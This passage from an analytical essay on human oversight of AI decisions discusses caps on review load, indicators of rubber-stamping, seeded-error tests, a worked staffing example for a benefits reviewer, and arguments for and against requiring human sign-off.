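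Volume caps are harder to apply when outsiders submit the work. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI drafting. He proposes capping the total load admitted to review and measuring it by features that software can count, such as claims and pages, because an application with 50 claims and 120 pages takes far more work than one with three claims and ten pages. In his simulation, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. In most runs, that advantage disappeared if the cap's effect faded within about six years. He assumed the simulation's inputs instead of measuring them.

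Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a theoretical article on AI in software security, proposes some of the same indicators and adds others. One is the share of decisions in which the reviewer recorded her own judgement before seeing the machine's. Another compares her override rate with the machine's measured error rate, which corrects the main weakness of using override rates alone. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is too strong for short periods, because a small batch may contain no errors. But if 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding nothing to change in 300 of them, so it is fair to suspect a reviewer who changes none.

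Ghanem also offers a way to check whether seeded errors resemble real ones:

ρ = miss rate on the machine's own errors / miss rate on errors planted independently

If a reviewer misses 10 per cent of the planted errors and 30 per cent of the machine's own, ρ is 3, and the seeded test understates her miss rate on real errors by a factor of three. This could easily happen, because people may invent cruder errors than a fluent machine makes. Replaying past near-misses, as Gradient Institute suggests, would help. It also recommends having people judge such cases with ample time and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under a normal load, which would show how much more reviewers miss when rushed.

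*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies that use AI to develop AI. They would record whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects emerged and how long these took to find, using random samples for some kinds of output. Recording the time to discovery is a useful addition because a low defect count may only mean that nobody has noticed the defects yet. The paper rates the proposal's feasibility as low to moderate.

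All these measures depend on which outputs reach a reviewer. Yorke had eight versions of one AI classifier sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic, and applied to each a hypothetical rule that any output with a confidence score below 0.99 goes to a person. The rule flagged 11 questions (0.9 per cent) in one version and 492 (41.0 per cent) in another, although accuracy across the eight versions ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. Part of the difference may come from how she extracted the scores, but an employer could make the same mistake, and a change of prompt could then multiply a reviewer's work or nearly eliminate it.

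### A worked example for one reviewer

Suppose an AI system produces 200 decisions a day on applications for financial help, and a proper review of each takes ten minutes. A reviewer with six hours a day for this work can review 36 files. If she had to sign all 200, she would have 108 seconds for each.

The employer could instead have her read every refusal that would be hard to reverse (24 a day in this example) and release the other 176 decisions without a signature. She would spend the rest of her time on two kinds of check.

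| Daily work | Files | Minutes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high-stakes decisions | 24 | 240 | Catch errors before they take effect |
| Random sample of the other 176 | 8 | 80 | Measure the machine's errors |
| Seeded errors | 4 | 40 | Measure the reviewer's misses |
| Total | 36 | 360 | |

In a five-day week the reviewer sees 20 seeded errors. The employer could count six or more misses as a failed check. A reviewer who normally catches 90 per cent would fail in about 1 per cent of weeks, and one who catches half would fail in 98 per cent. Even the good reviewer would have about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in a 46-week year, so the employer should not dismiss anyone for a single failure.

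After a failed check, a colleague would reread a random 30 of that week's 120 high-stakes files, which takes five hours, and would reread the rest only if the 30 contained errors. The reviewer would spend the next week on two-thirds of her usual load, with the same number of seeds. If her catch rate recovers, the load was probably too heavy and the limit should come down; otherwise, she needs training or different work. The Pap smear rule's penalty of rescreening a whole day's slides is a strong deterrent, but the laboratory learns little from it about the cause.

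The random sample covers 40 released decisions a week, and finding three or more faulty ones would suspend automatic release. Suppose 2 per cent of decisions are normally faulty and a software update raises the figure to 10 per cent. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of faults would have a 71 per cent chance of triggering the suspension in the first week after the update. At the normal fault rate, the same reviewer would cause a false alarm about one week in 28. A reviewer who catches only half of faults would have a 32 per cent chance of triggering the suspension in the first week. The sample is therefore a much weaker safeguard if the reviewer misses many of the seeded errors.

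This design misses fewer serious errors than skimming every file, but slightly more errors overall. At a 2 per cent fault rate, four of the 200 daily decisions are faulty. If skimming catches a quarter of them, three get through, compared with about 3.4 under the design. Skimming would miss nearly two faulty high-stakes decisions a week, while the design would miss about one a month. This advantage depends on sorting the files correctly before anyone reads them, and Yorke's results give reason for caution about that step.

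If output rises to 300 a day and 12 per cent are still high-stakes, those files alone will take all 360 minutes. An employer who will not slow the software or hire someone will be tempted to drop the seeds and the sample, and would then be unable to tell if the reviewing got worse.

### Whether to require a signature at all

Supporters of required review can argue that reviewers usually failed because somebody denied them time, information or authority, and that rules can supply these. The patent research supports the point about time. Ghanem takes a strict version of this view, holding that a person who lacks the competence, information or time to decide should not count as oversight.

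Ben Green, whose work Yorke cites, argues that policies requiring human oversight often rest on untested assumptions about what reviewers can do. On this view, requiring oversight can legitimise a faulty system. A public agency may buy software it would not trust on its own because an official will sign each result, and then treat the signature as a reason not to test the software. The official is also convenient to blame. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which someone is held responsible without having real control.

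The objection is strongest when the signature replaces testing. It is weaker against a law that requires both, as the AI Act does on paper, although providers assess many high-risk systems themselves. Removing the signature would not make an agency test its software, and a few misjudged people would lose their only chance of someone noticing the error.

Others would check results instead of requiring sign-off. Ghanem argues that people must still decide what a system is for, answer for what it does and have the power to stop it, but that none of this requires approving individual actions. The system could act alone on matters that are easy to undo, within limits set by a named person, while people audit a sample. He predicts that at high volume such an audit would catch more errors than approval of every item. Nobody has tested this directly. He says the prediction would be refuted if reviewers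 kept catching the same share of errors as their volume rose.

He also cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws. That is a strong result, but the organisers knew the answers, whereas in much professional sign-off a mistake may leave no trace. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If other AI systems do the checking, they may share the first one's mistakes. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions agreed with one another but not with the human coders on 191 of 1,199 questions, though the coders may sometimes have been wrong.

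Naito objects to accepting unread signatures once a machine errs less often than people, because the number of decisions matters too. If the error rate halves from 2 to 1 per cent while output grows from 1,000 decisions to 5,000, errors rise from 20 to 50. Defenders of automation could reply that the extra 4,000 decisions also did some good. That is a fair reply for loans or benefits that people would otherwise have waited months for.

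Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can discover a wrong decision in time to undo it. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion. A blocked account that reopens automatically after an hour hardly needs a signature. But an audit that finds a wrongful deportation or a missed cancer six months later comes too late for the person affected, though it may improve the system for other people.

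An audit of results protects people on average, but someone refused benefits wants a person to look at her own file, even if a mistake would be easy to undo. Britain's act partly meets this demand by letting people get human intervention after an automated decision. That costs far less than reviewing every case in advance, but it helps only those who ask, and Cigna expected few patients to appeal.
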